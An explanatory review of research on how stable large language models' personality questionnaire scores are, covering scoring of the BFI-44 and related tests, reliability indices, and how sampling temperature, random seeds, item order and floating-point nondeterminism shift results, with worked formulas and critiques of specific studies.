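# How Stable Are Personality Test Scores of Large Language Models? The Effects of Temperature, Random Seed and Context

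## How a language model is given a personality test

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about a person, and the respondent rates how well each one fits. Psychologists add up the ratings and treat the totals as measures of traits, which are lasting tendencies to think, feel and behave in certain ways. The best-known set of traits, the Big Five, consists of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reported the results as the models' personalities.

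*Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this literature and found no consensus even about a single model. One group got the same personality type from ChatGPT across several languages, phrasings and question orders, while another got conflicting answers from language models after changing only the order of the answer options. These disagreements are partly due to differences in procedure between studies, which a table of trait scores does not show.

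### Items and trait scores

The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, is the most common questionnaire in this work. *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a collection of questionnaires, reprints all 44 items with the scoring key. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who ...", and the respondent writes a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

Eight of the items measure extraversion, including "is talkative", "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved". Agreeing with "is reserved" indicates lower extraversion, so the item is reverse-keyed, and the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. If a respondent gives "is talkative" a 4, "is outgoing, sociable" a 5 and "is reserved" a 2, the 2 becomes a 4 and the three items average 4.33. The trait score is the average of all eight items after reversing the reverse-keyed ones. Some papers use the sum, which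 for extraversion runs from 8 to 40.

Reverse-keyed items are meant to reveal response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says, but they are more effective on some scales than others. A respondent who answered 5 to every statement would score 3.5 for extraversion, where three of the eight items are reverse-keyed, and about 3.2 for agreeableness, where four of nine are. The same respondent would score 4.2 for openness, where only two of ten are. A language model's high openness score may therefore partly reflect response bias.

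A handful of other instruments recur in the research:

- The BFI-2 is a 60-item revision of the BFI. It keeps the five traits, renames two of them and divides them into 15 narrower facets, as Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* sets out.
- The HEXACO-100 has 100 items and six traits, the addition being honesty-humility.
- The Short Dark Triad, which Jones and Paulhus, in *Introducing the Short Dark Triad (SD3)*, developed, measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with 27 items.
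- The EPQR-A is a short form of Hans Eysenck's questionnaire, with 24 yes-or-no questions on extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and a "lie" scale for answers too good to be true.
- The IPIP-NEO is a freely available Big Five test. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, describe the original of 300 items and the shorter version of 120.

Psychologists wrote all of these tests for people, and some items fit a computer program badly. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) therefore also tried reworded versions in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a study of more than two dozen models. For example, they changed "is depressed, blue" to "focuses on negative aspects". They caution that nobody has validated the new wording as a measure of the old trait.

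### From a prompt to a number

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single digit. To give the model a test item, the researcher puts the item in a prompt. In their prompt, Tosato and colleagues announced a psychological evaluation, explained the scale from 1 to 5, gave one statement and told the model twice to answer with a single digit and no explanation.

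From this text, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. In an invented example, the probabilities for "is talkative" might be 0.67 for the token "4", 0.24 for "5" and 0.09 for "3". The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A parser, a small program that searches the reply for a usable number, records the answer. One pass through the whole questionnaire is called a run.

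The sampling temperature and the random seed control how each token is drawn. The model's raw scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so raising it spreads the choice over more tokens. Temperature 0 stands for greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. The random seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so the same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same answers. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the seed has no effect on it.

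In the example, greedy decoding returns a 4 every time. Sampling at the stated odds returns answers that average 4.15, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.55. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't show that a third of the probability was on other answers, and a small change in the prompt might make "5" the most likely answer. Instead of sampling an answer, some researchers read it directly from the token probabilities, an approach that Wen and colleagues list alongside parsers and pattern-matching.

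When a model reasons in writing before it answers, randomness enters well before the final digit. Each token of the reasoning is sampled, and the probabilities for the digit depend on the text before it. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their experiments at temperature 0 but used 0.6 to compare reasoning and non-reasoning modes, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0.

Some replies also contain no number. Many chat models are set up to decline questions about personal opinions and experiences, and researchers get round this by demanding only a digit, adding a role description or rephrasing the items. How they handle the remaining failures affects the score. If a model declined only the items about sadness and worry, the average of its other answers would be a score on a different test. Tosato and colleagues discarded the entire run if any answer was invalid. This hardly ever happened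 with their prompt, and the worst condition, reasoning, lost 0.35% of runs.

A model's answer to an item also depends on the context, which is all the text the model receives before answering, including instructions, any persona it is told to adopt, earlier items and answers, and other conversation. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the context. For a given model, the answer therefore depends almost entirely on the context, the temperature and the random draws, although small rounding differences in the computation can also affect it.

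### Three ways to administer the test

Researchers can put each item to the model in a fresh conversation, so that the context holds only the instructions and one statement. Neither the order of the items nor the answers to other items can then affect an answer. The wording of the statement and instructions can still change the score, and so can random sampling if the temperature is above 0. At temperature 0 with fixed wording, every run should return the same 44 answers. Tosato and colleagues paraphrased the items when they measured variability without conversation history, because shuffling them would have changed nothing.

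Asking each item in a fresh conversation also makes the random variation in different items independent, so it partly cancels when the answers are averaged into a trait score. If all eight extraversion items had an SD of 0.55, as in the example above, the SD of the trait score would be 0.55 divided by the square root of 8, or about 0.2. Most of the variability figures in Tosato and colleagues are item-level SDs (the spread of answers to one item across runs). A reader who took them for trait-level SDs (the spread of the whole trait score) could considerably overestimate how much trait scores vary.

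Alternatively, researchers can present the items one after another in a single conversation and keep the earlier answers in the context. The last statement then comes after 43 others and the model's answers to them, so both the order of the items and each earlier answer matter. If the model happens to produce an improbable 5 on the third item, that 5 stays in the context for the remaining 41, and later answers may fall in line with it. Errors on different items are then no longer independent. In the extreme case where all eight extraversion answers moved up and down together (after flipping), averaging them would not reduce the variation, and the trait-level SD would stay at 0.55. Earlier answers could instead steady later ones, and only measurement can show which happens in a given model. Tosato and colleagues used this format for their main experiments, at temperature 0 with 250 random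 item orders, so that order was the only intended difference between runs.

The cheapest method is to send all 44 items in one prompt and have the model write 44 numbers. This resembles the paper form a human respondent fills in. Order and earlier answers matter here too, since each number the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Later items can also influence earlier answers, because all the statements are in the context before the model gives its first answer. If the model skips a statement, the parser may assign the remaining answers to the wrong items unless each number comes with its item's index.

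Two studies of the same model at the same temperature can thus report very different stability, and both can be correct.

### Measures of reliability

Psychologists commonly check whether a questionnaire gives dependable scores by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation is called the test-retest reliability. It is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 if the first scores do not help predict the second.

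Suppose three respondents score 2, 3 and 4 on extraversion the first time and 3, 4 and 5 the second time. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though every score rose by a point. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is sensitive to this shift because it measures the share of total variance that lies between respondents rather than between repeated measurements of the same respondent. Here, each respondent's two scores have a variance of 0.5. The respondents' averages (2.5, 3.5 and 4.5) have a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is measurement noise, leaving 0.75 as the variance between respondents. The ICC is therefore 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. This is the simplest version of the ICC. Others exist, including one that ignores a shift common to all respondents, so researchers who report an ICC should specify which version they used.

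Both indices need several respondents who differ from one another. Neither is defined for a single model tested 250 times, which is why so many studies of language models report an SD instead. Converting between an SD and either index requires knowing how much the models differ. Suppose a trait score has an SD of 0.3 across runs. If the models being compared differ widely, with an SD of 1 between their long-run averages, the ICC is 0.92. If they are similar, with an SD of 0.2 between those averages, the same noise across runs gives an ICC of 0.31.

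Cronbach's alpha requires only one administration of a test. It measures how strongly the items of one scale vary together across respondents. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, alpha for extraversion goes up. Papers often call alpha "the reliability" of a test, but this overstates what it shows. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so adding items can raise it even when r stays the same. A hundred items with an average correlation of only 0.05 have an alpha of 0.84.

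*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) compared alpha with retest reliability in 416 adults who took the HEXACO-100 twice, about 13 days apart. The narrow facet of unconventionality had an alpha of only .54 but a retest correlation of .78. Its four items had little in common, but people answered them much the same way both times. Across all 25 facets, retest reliability correlated with how well people's self-ratings matched ratings by someone who knew them (rank correlation of .69), while alpha was almost unrelated to that match (−.07).

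### How steady people are

In the same study, people's scores on the six broad traits had retest correlations between .86 and .92, while the median for a single item was .65. Trait scores are much steadier than answers to single items because each one averages over many items.

For the Big Five, the figures are a little lower and vary with the questionnaire and the interval. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, Carciofo, Yang and colleagues (2016) retested 91 people on a Chinese BFI-44 after five to six weeks and found correlations of .69 to .77. They cite earlier BFI-44 correlations of .76 to .83 over two weeks, and usually .80 to .90 over three months. A meta-analysis, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, pooled 848 retest coefficients from many studies and instruments and found averages from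 .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion. When adults retake a Big Five test within weeks or a few months, the correlation between their scores is usually roughly .7 to .9.

People's scores stay at a similar level over time, as well as in a similar rank order. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, which included Big Five scales as a comparison for its main tasks, reported correlations of .68 to .93 over five weeks and ICCs of .67 to .93. If everyone's scores had drifted upwards, as in the example of the three respondents, an ICC that counts such shifts would have been well below the correlation.

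When people retake a test, the interval has to be long enough for them to forget their answers and short enough for them not to change. Henry and colleagues settle on about two weeks, but acknowledge that there is little theoretical reason to prefer two weeks to three or six. The interval does not matter in this way for a language model with fixed weights, which neither remembers the first test nor changes before the second. If the researcher also keeps the context the same and decodes greedily, the retest should reproduce the original scores, so perfect reliability would be uninformative. A retest of a model is informative only when something changes between runs, such as the seed, the item order, the wording or the preceding conversation, and the meaning of the result depends on which of these changed.

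Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, with errors that cancel over enough repetitions. Random draws fit this description well. In the "is talkative" example, the long-run average is 4.15, and averaging more runs will bring the result closer to it. The effects of item order fit less well. If a model scored 4.5 on extraversion under one order and 3 under another, the average of 3.75 might not correspond to anything the model does in an actual conversation. And if a few paragraphs of unrelated chat moved the score by as much as the gap between two models, it would be odd to call that gap a difference in personality.

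Wen and colleagues point out that giving a language model a personality test rests on two assumptions: that the model acquired a personality in training, and that tests made for people can measure it. An unstable score casts doubt on both but does not by itself show which one is wrong. It is hard to tell which changes in a score are error and which show that there was nothing stable to measure.

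## How sampling temperature moves a score

### The formula and a worked item

Suppose a model is about to answer an item on a scale from 1 to 5, and its raw scores for the tokens "1" to "5" are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3. The softmax formula turns the raw score z of each option into a probability p:

p(option i) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_5 / T)]

T is the sampling temperature, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At T = 1, the five exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39, 54.60 and 20.09, which add up to 85.79. The token "4" therefore has a probability of 54.60 / 85.79, or 64%, and the mean answer over many draws is 4.05. Other temperatures give different results for the same raw scores:

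| Temperature | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Mean answer | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 11.7% | 4.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 63.6% | 23.4% | 4.05 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 9.6% | 15.8% | 42.9% | 26.0% | 3.74 | 1.12 |
| Limit of very high T | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | 1.41 |

Temperature thus changes the mean as well as the spread. The mean rises to about 4.11 near T = 0.65, drops below 4 at about T = 1.15 and then sinks towards 3. This happens because an option's odds against the leading one depend on the gap between them divided by T. The token "5" trails "4" by one point, so it is 14% as likely as "4" at T = 0.5 and 37% as likely at T = 1. The token "1" trails by four points and is only 2% as likely as "4" even at T = 1. A modest temperature therefore mostly raises the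 probability of the runner-up, here "5", which raises the mean. The low options gain much probability only at higher temperatures. If the runner-up had been "3", the mean would have fallen from the start.

The mean changes with temperature T at a rate of −Cov(x, z) / T², where x is an option's number, z is its raw score, and the covariance is computed with the option probabilities at T. Raising the temperature therefore lowers the mean when higher-numbered options tend to have higher raw scores, and raises it when they tend to have lower ones.

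As temperature increases, the options approach equal probability and the average answer to every item approaches 3. Reverse scoring leaves a 3 unchanged, so all trait scores approach 3 too. At a high enough temperature, a model that scores as very agreeable at low temperatures and one that scores as hostile would both score as moderate.

Temperature 0 causes a different problem, because greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of any change that tips a near-tie between two answers. Suppose that on a second invented item, "4" has a raw score of 4, "2" has 3.9, and the other options are far behind. Greedy decoding returns a 4, as it did for the first item, although at T = 1 the model would answer 2 in almost half of all runs and average 3.05. If a small change in wording then added 0.2 to the raw score of "2", the greedy answer would drop by two points, while the mean at T = 1 would drop by only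 0.1.

Reading the token probabilities avoids this problem. For an item asked on its own, one query is enough to calculate the mean answer at any temperature without sampling.

### Tokens that are not answers

The worked item included only the five digit tokens, but a real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each have a raw score of −12. Their combined probability is 0.7% at T = 1, 54% at T = 1.5 and 93% at T = 2. At the two higher temperatures, each of these tokens is still very unlikely, but together they are more likely than the digits. Some programs reduce this effect by excluding the least probable tokens before sampling.

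The extra tokens do not change the relative odds of the digits, so a researcher who discards an invalid answer and asks again gets the same mean for that item. Discarding the whole run loses more data. With a failure rate of 0.7% per answer, only about 73% of 44-item runs would be kept, and at T = 1.5 practically none would.

Real models fail in much the same way at high temperatures. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotion ratings, found that most models wrote incoherent text at a temperature of 2. At 1.5, the open-source models no longer wrote gibberish, but they missed the required format so often that the parser skipped more than 70% of their responses. The researchers settled on a temperature of 1 for those models.

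Lowering the temperature also has a drawback, at least for researchers who want a realistic spread of answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared model answers with real survey data and found that, at low temperatures, both models gave practically the same answer every time to several items. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but changed the rate of invalid responses, and the study found no natural value that would suit every purpose.

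### Early results from GPT-3

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) varied temperature in one of the earliest personality tests of a language model, *Who is GPT-3?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, one item per prompt, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected 100 answers to each item at every temperature above 0, and one answer at 0.

As expected, the SDs of the six trait scores rose with temperature, from between 0.05 and 0.07 at 0.1 to between 0.19 and 0.24 at 1. The means hardly changed. Agreeableness changed most, from 3.10 at temperature 0 to 3.28 at 1, which is about a third of the SD among people in the comparison samples. Extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness all moved slightly away from the midpoint of 3, as the mean in the worked item does at first. Under the formula, means need not move toward the midpoint at temperatures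 this low.

The effect is much clearer in a second questionnaire from the same study, which measured ten personal values on a scale from 1 to 6. At a temperature of 0.1, six of the ten values scored the maximum of 6.0, so random variation could only lower them. At a temperature of 1, these six scores fell to between 4.57 (power) and 5.82 (benevolence). However, power scored 5.0 at temperature 0, even though all 100 runs at 0.1 gave 6.0. Greedy decoding should have returned the same answers as those runs, so something besides temperature probably differed.

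Miotto and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for its age and gender. At temperature 0, the answers were 33 and female. At temperature 1, the gender was female in 60% of the runs, and the average age was 25.6, with answers ranging from 13 to 75. Reporting only the temperature 0 answers would have suggested a stable identity, even though the token probabilities were spread across different answers.

Missing answers may have affected this study's statistics. Only 1.73% of the HEXACO answers contained no number, but the degrees of freedom of the main test imply that it included about 505 of the 1,001 runs, as would be expected if a single missing answer excluded a run. The test also gave a steeper slope for agreeableness (0.40 points per unit of temperature) than the published means, which rise by 0.18 over the same range.

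### Drift and jumps in later GPT models

Yes-or-no questions test the formula more cleanly than five-point scales because, with only two options, the probability of the less likely answer can only rise towards 50% as the temperature goes up. A respondent who answered at random would get half the points on average.

Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, gave three OpenAI models the EPQR-A in Spanish, with 100 runs at each of four temperatures. Each of its four scales has six items and runs from 0 to 6, so random answers would average 3. Five of the twelve combinations of model and scale show the range of results (means, with SDs across runs in brackets):

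| Model and scale | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, neuroticism | 0.05 (0.22) | 0.38 (0.89) | 1.61 (1.87) | 2.12 (1.89) |
| GPT-3.5, extraversion | 5.44 (0.50) | 5.54 (0.56) | 5.24 (0.82) | 4.86 (1.01) |
| GPT-4, psychoticism | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.08 (0.27) | 0.19 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| GPT-4o, extraversion | 0.26 (1.19) | 3.41 (2.59) | 3.61 (2.41) | 3.60 (2.20) |
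| GPT-4o, neuroticism | 4.68 (1.46) | 2.82 (2.41) | 2.79 (2.26) | 2.67 (2.00) |

Mean scores generally moved toward the midpoint of 3 when the temperature rose. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the mean was closer to 3 at a temperature of 1.5 than at 0. The exception was GPT-4o's psychoticism score, which fell from 1.81 to 1.60.

The formula also roughly predicts how much GPT-3.5's neuroticism score changes with temperature. If the less neurotic answer leads by the same margin on all six items, the mean of 1.61 at T = 1 implies a lead of 1.0 in the raw scores. With that lead, the formula predicts means of 0.72 at T = 0.5 and 2.04 at T = 1.5, and the measured means were 0.38 and 2.12. GPT-4's low psychoticism score also fits the formula, since a score barely changes with temperature when the leading answers are far ahead.

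GPT-4o's extraversion score does not fit this simple version of the formula. At temperature 0 it was close to zero, so the introverted answer was the most probable one on nearly every item. If each item had kept its own fixed probabilities, none of these answers could have flipped in more than half of the runs, and the scale could not have averaged more than 3 at any temperature. It averaged 3.41 at temperature 0.5 and about 3.6 at the two higher temperatures. The spread at 0.5 fits even less well. Six independent yes-or-no answers with a mean total of 3.41 have an SD of at most 1.21, but the measured SD was 2.59, so the answers within a run must have been positively correlated.

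The formula still applies to each token, but only for a given context. Ferreira and colleagues appear to have sent the whole questionnaire in one prompt, in which case each sampled answer became part of the context for the next. Suppose the model was close to undecided on an early item. Greedy decoding would choose the same answer almost every time, and the later answers would follow from it. At a temperature of 0.5, many runs would begin with the other answer and stay extraverted throughout. This would explain the jump, the wide spread, and why the score barely changed between 0.5 and 1.5, but proving it would require the answers to individual items, not just means and SDs.

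Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 moved GPT-4o's extraversion score by about 1.7 human SDs, based on the Spanish students whom Ferreira and colleagues used for comparison (SD = 1.83). A researcher who tested only at temperature 0 would have called the model extremely introverted and fairly neurotic. Ferreira and colleagues used the default of 1 for the rest of their work and describe GPT-4o's extraversion as medium. But with a mean of 3.61 and an SD of 2.41, many individual runs must have been far from medium, so the average combines very different self-descriptions.

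The researchers chose the default temperature because the differences between 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seemed unclear. That is reasonable for GPT-4o but less so for GPT-3.5, whose neuroticism score rose more than fivefold over the same range.

### Opposite trends in six small models

*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) covers the widest range of temperatures. Six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B, took the 60-item BFI-2 at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion increased (r = 0.50). The other three traits were not significantly correlated with temperature.

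They explain this by pointing to research on human creativity. Neurotic people tend to be less creative and extraverts more creative, and a higher temperature makes a model's text more varied. They don't go so far as to treat temperature as a psychological quantity, but the parallel adds little, because a program that picked numbers at random would produce highly varied answers and score 3 on both traits.

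The pull to the midpoint is a simpler candidate explanation. If it is correct, neuroticism must be above 3 and extraversion below 3 at low temperatures. The correlations cannot confirm this because they show only the direction of each trend, not the level of the scores. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's suggestion that the models have a "less emotionally reactive profile" is a hint against it for neuroticism. If that means scores below 3, neuroticism moved away from the midpoint as it fell. The score on a five-point item can do this over part of the temperature range, as the worked item's did, but it must eventually move back toward the midpoint as temperature rises. The pull to the midpoint therefore remains a possible explanation of the two trends, but it is not established. The researchers have shared their data, so others can check the levels.

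Each model took the test only once at each temperature, which also limits what the correlations can show. With 21 settings, a steady trend can still stand out from the noise, but a bump at one temperature could be chance. If all twelve items of a BFI-2 trait were independent and behaved like the worked item, sampling alone would give one model's trait score an SD of 0.21 at T = 1 and 0.32 at T = 2.

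Pooling the six models is a bigger weakness. Scores on every trait except neuroticism differed significantly between models. The regressions seem to have used one average per temperature, because the paper reports that the correlation of −0.19 for agreeableness was not significant. It would have been significant with all 126 separate scores (six models at 21 settings). An average can rise because all six models rise or because one of them changes a lot, and opposite trends in different models can cancel out. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that pooling may hide effects in individual models, and they make no causal claim. They also note that answers were fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.5 and unstable above it. Small models are prone to invalid answers near the top of the temperature range, so how the researchers handled those answers could also have influenced the trends.

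### When temperature makes little difference

In some studies, temperature hardly affects scores. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, it mainly changed response format and length, while the numerical ratings stayed largely the same. A few more comparisons were statistically significant at the highest temperatures, but the effects were very small. This is compatible with the formula, which predicts little change when one answer is much more probable than the others.

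*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the variety of answers by their entropy, which is 0 bits if all answers are identical and 2.32 bits if five options are equally common. On six items about the habit of always looking for the best option, people's answers averaged 2.20 bits, while models without a persona reached only 1.24 bits. Giving the models a persona based on one other questionnaire raised this to 2.01 bits without changing the temperature, and no increase in temperature came close to that gain. In the worked item, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the entropy from 1.44 to 2.01 bits. Temperature probably has less effect in real models because their leading answer is further ahead of the others than in this invented example. A persona changes the raw scores themselves, whereas raising the temperature only flattens them.

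How stable a scale seems also depends on how researchers measure stability. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models eleven questionnaires in Russian, with three runs at each available temperature setting (the default, 0 or 0.1, and 1). Scores on personality questionnaires such as the BFI-2 were very stable across runs and settings, while scores on depression and anxiety scales varied most. The team compares this with findings that people's symptoms fluctuate more than their traits.

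Their measure was the coefficient of variation, the SD divided by the mean. It makes any scale with a low mean look unstable, and a model whose answers indicate almost no symptoms has a mean close to zero on a depression scale. If a model scores 0 in eight of nine runs and above 0 in the ninth, the coefficient is exactly 300%, whether the ninth score is 1 or 20. Two of the 22 models had a maximum of exactly 300%. GPT-5.5, with six runs, had a maximum of 245%, the value for five zeros and one positive score.

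Fedorinina and colleagues warn that a near-zero mean can inflate the coefficient of variation, but note that some values above 200% occurred on scales with higher means. A coefficient above 200% over nine runs is possible only if a single run contributed more than half of all the points, so it is better evidence of an occasional outlier than of a generally unsteady model. The difference between clinical and personality scales may be real, but SDs on a common scale would be better evidence for it. The study also pooled the temperature settings with the repeated runs, so its figures do not show how much of the variation was due to temperature.

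The limited temperature settings on some models are a practical problem for future work. Fifteen of the study's 22 models could run at temperature 0, and the two Gemma models could run at 0.1. The other five, Kimi K2.5 and four OpenAI models including GPT-5.5, offered only the default and 1, which are the same setting if the default is 1. Researchers cannot use greedy decoding on such models or test whether their scores drift to the midpoint. Unless the provider returns token probabilities, they can only repeat the questionnaire at that one setting.

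## Random seeds and repeated runs

### What a seed changes

The random seed is the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator, the formula that produces the numbers used for sampling. To choose a token, the software can divide the range from 0 to 1 among the options in proportion to their probabilities, then pick the option whose share contains the generator's next number. In the worked item at a temperature of 1, the token "1" covers the numbers up to 0.012, "2" the numbers from there to 0.044, "3" up to 0.130, "4" up to 0.766 and "5" the rest. A draw of 0.50 therefore returns a 4, and 0.80 returns a 5.

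The seed does not affect these probabilities. If a model scores higher on extraversion with seed 42 than with seed 41, the difference comes from the random draws, and there is no reason to expect the same difference on another questionnaire. Running a test with ten different seeds is equivalent to running it ten times without choosing a seed, but choosing one lets someone else repeat the same run.

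It also matters when the software sets the seed. If it sets the seed once, at the start, the whole experiment is repeatable and each run still gets its own draws. If it resets the seed before each run, all runs should come out the same, and a hundred runs provide no more information than one. Resetting it before every item is worse when each item has its own conversation, because every item may then get the same draw. On a scale of twelve items like the worked one, with no reverse-keyed items, a draw of 0.80 would produce a 5 on every item. The trait-level SD across seeds would be 0.74, the same as for a single item, whereas independent draws would reduce it to 0.21.

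*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested whether the same settings give the same score twice. Its 11 models answered a Big Five questionnaire under 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), then answered it again in independent sessions. For openness, the correlation between the two sets of scores was close to 0, so a combination that put a model above its own average the first time did not predictably do so the second time. With 30 personas in place of the 27 combinations, the correlation was 0.61. It was higher partly because the SD of openness was about twice as large across personas as across combinations, so there was more variation to reproduce.

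### Independent and linked answers

How much the draws affect a trait score depends on whether the answers within a run are independent. Suppose that each of a scale's k items has an SD of s across runs, and that the average correlation between the answers to two different items is r. The SD of the trait score, taken as the average of the items, is then:

trait-level SD = s × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

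When r is 0, this reduces to s divided by the square root of k. For eight items with an SD of 0.55, the trait-level SD is 0.19 if the answers are independent and 0.25 if they correlate at just 0.1. The difference grows with scale length. With 100 items, the trait-level SD is 0.06 if the answers are independent and 0.18 if they correlate at 0.1. At that correlation, it stays above s√r, which is 0.17, however many items are added.

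When a model answers each item in its own conversation, r should be 0, and short scales should be the noisiest. Two items like the one in the worked example would give a trait-level SD of 0.52, compared with 0.21 for twelve. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which used questionnaires of 10 to 300 items, found that error tended to be larger and more variable on the shortest ones, although not for every model and trait. One of its methods used a separate call for every item, which was so demanding that the researchers avoided repeated runs of the most resource-intensive setups with the 300-item questionnaire.

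The formula also gives the correlation between GPT-4o's extraversion answers in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. At a temperature of 0.5, the score had a mean of 3.41 out of 6 and an SD of 2.59. If all six yes-or-no items have the same mean, the probability of an extraverted answer is 3.41 / 6, or 0.568, and six independent items would have a total variance of 6 × 0.568 × 0.432, or 1.47. The observed variance is 2.59², or 6.71, which is 4.56 times as large. For six items, this ratio equals 1 + 5r, so r is about 0.71. If the items have different means, independent items would have a smaller total variance, so r would be higher.

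The mean and SD also imply that GPT-4o gave either six extraverted answers or six introverted ones in at least 55% of runs, compared with 4% if its answers had been independent. For a run with score X, the product X(6 − X) is 0 if X is 0 or 6, and at least 5 for any score in between. Its average over all runs is 6 × 3.41 − (2.59² + 3.41²), or about 2.1, so at most about 43% of runs can have scored from 1 to 5, or 45% allowing for rounding.

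This pattern is consistent with an early draw influencing the later answers in each run. It also makes it more likely that Ferreira and colleagues put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, because separate draws in separate conversations would have left the answers uncorrelated. Their description of sending a persona followed by "the questionnaire prompt", in the singular, also suggests a single prompt.

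The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.61 at a temperature of 1 and 0.47 at 1.5. This makes sense if higher temperatures add noise to each answer and so weaken the influence of earlier answers. Not every model or scale shows correlations this high. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 had nearly the same mean extraversion score as GPT-4o (3.50) but an SD of only 1.33, which implies a correlation of about 0.04. GPT-4o's psychoticism score varied slightly less than it would if the answers were independent.

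### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so it should remove all of this variation. In the same study, however, only four of the twelve combinations of model and scale gave identical scores in all 100 runs at temperature 0. GPT-4o's extraversion score had a mean of 0.26 and an SD of 1.19. If all 100 runs were valid, these figures imply that four runs scored the maximum of 6 (completely extraverted), at least 94 scored 0 (completely introverted), and the remaining one or two scored 1 or 2.

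The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model's raw scores come from many such additions, at a much higher precision, and a different order can change their last digits.

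In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of additions varies mainly because the load on the server changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Many people had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor does many additions in parallel and the parts finish at unpredictable times, but the company argued that the usual computation contains hardly any steps where finishing order matters. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch, but users do not control which batch their request joins. The answer to a personality item can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

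A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example where rounding decides which word greedy decoding picks. Such cases seem uncommon for any one token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds, the outputs diverged rarely and at few positions. But a long reply is more likely to contain a near-tie, and once one token differs, all later tokens have a different context.

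Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. In these models, a small routing component sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If it rates two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. This can alter the raw scores by much more than the original rounding error.

GPT-4o's four extraverted runs fit this explanation well. If two answers to an early item were almost equally likely, rounding could have changed the choice in a few runs, and the later answers would have followed it. If each item had been asked in its own conversation, the same change would have moved the score by one point instead of six. The published figures are not enough to confirm that this happened.

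Fixing the seed does not solve the problem, because it controls only the draws. *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text even with a fixed seed and fixed sampling settings. Several groups have tried to remove the numerical differences themselves:

- Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these gave identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B but reduced the amount of text produced per second by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the loss to about 34%.
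- *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. Batch-independent routines slowed all 11 down, from a total of 931 tokens per second to about 415. The proposed alternative generates text with the fast routines, then checks it and rewrites any part that fails the check, so that most of the cost falls on the requests that need it.
- *CoRun* keeps the fast routines but pads every batch to the same size, so the order of the additions does not change.

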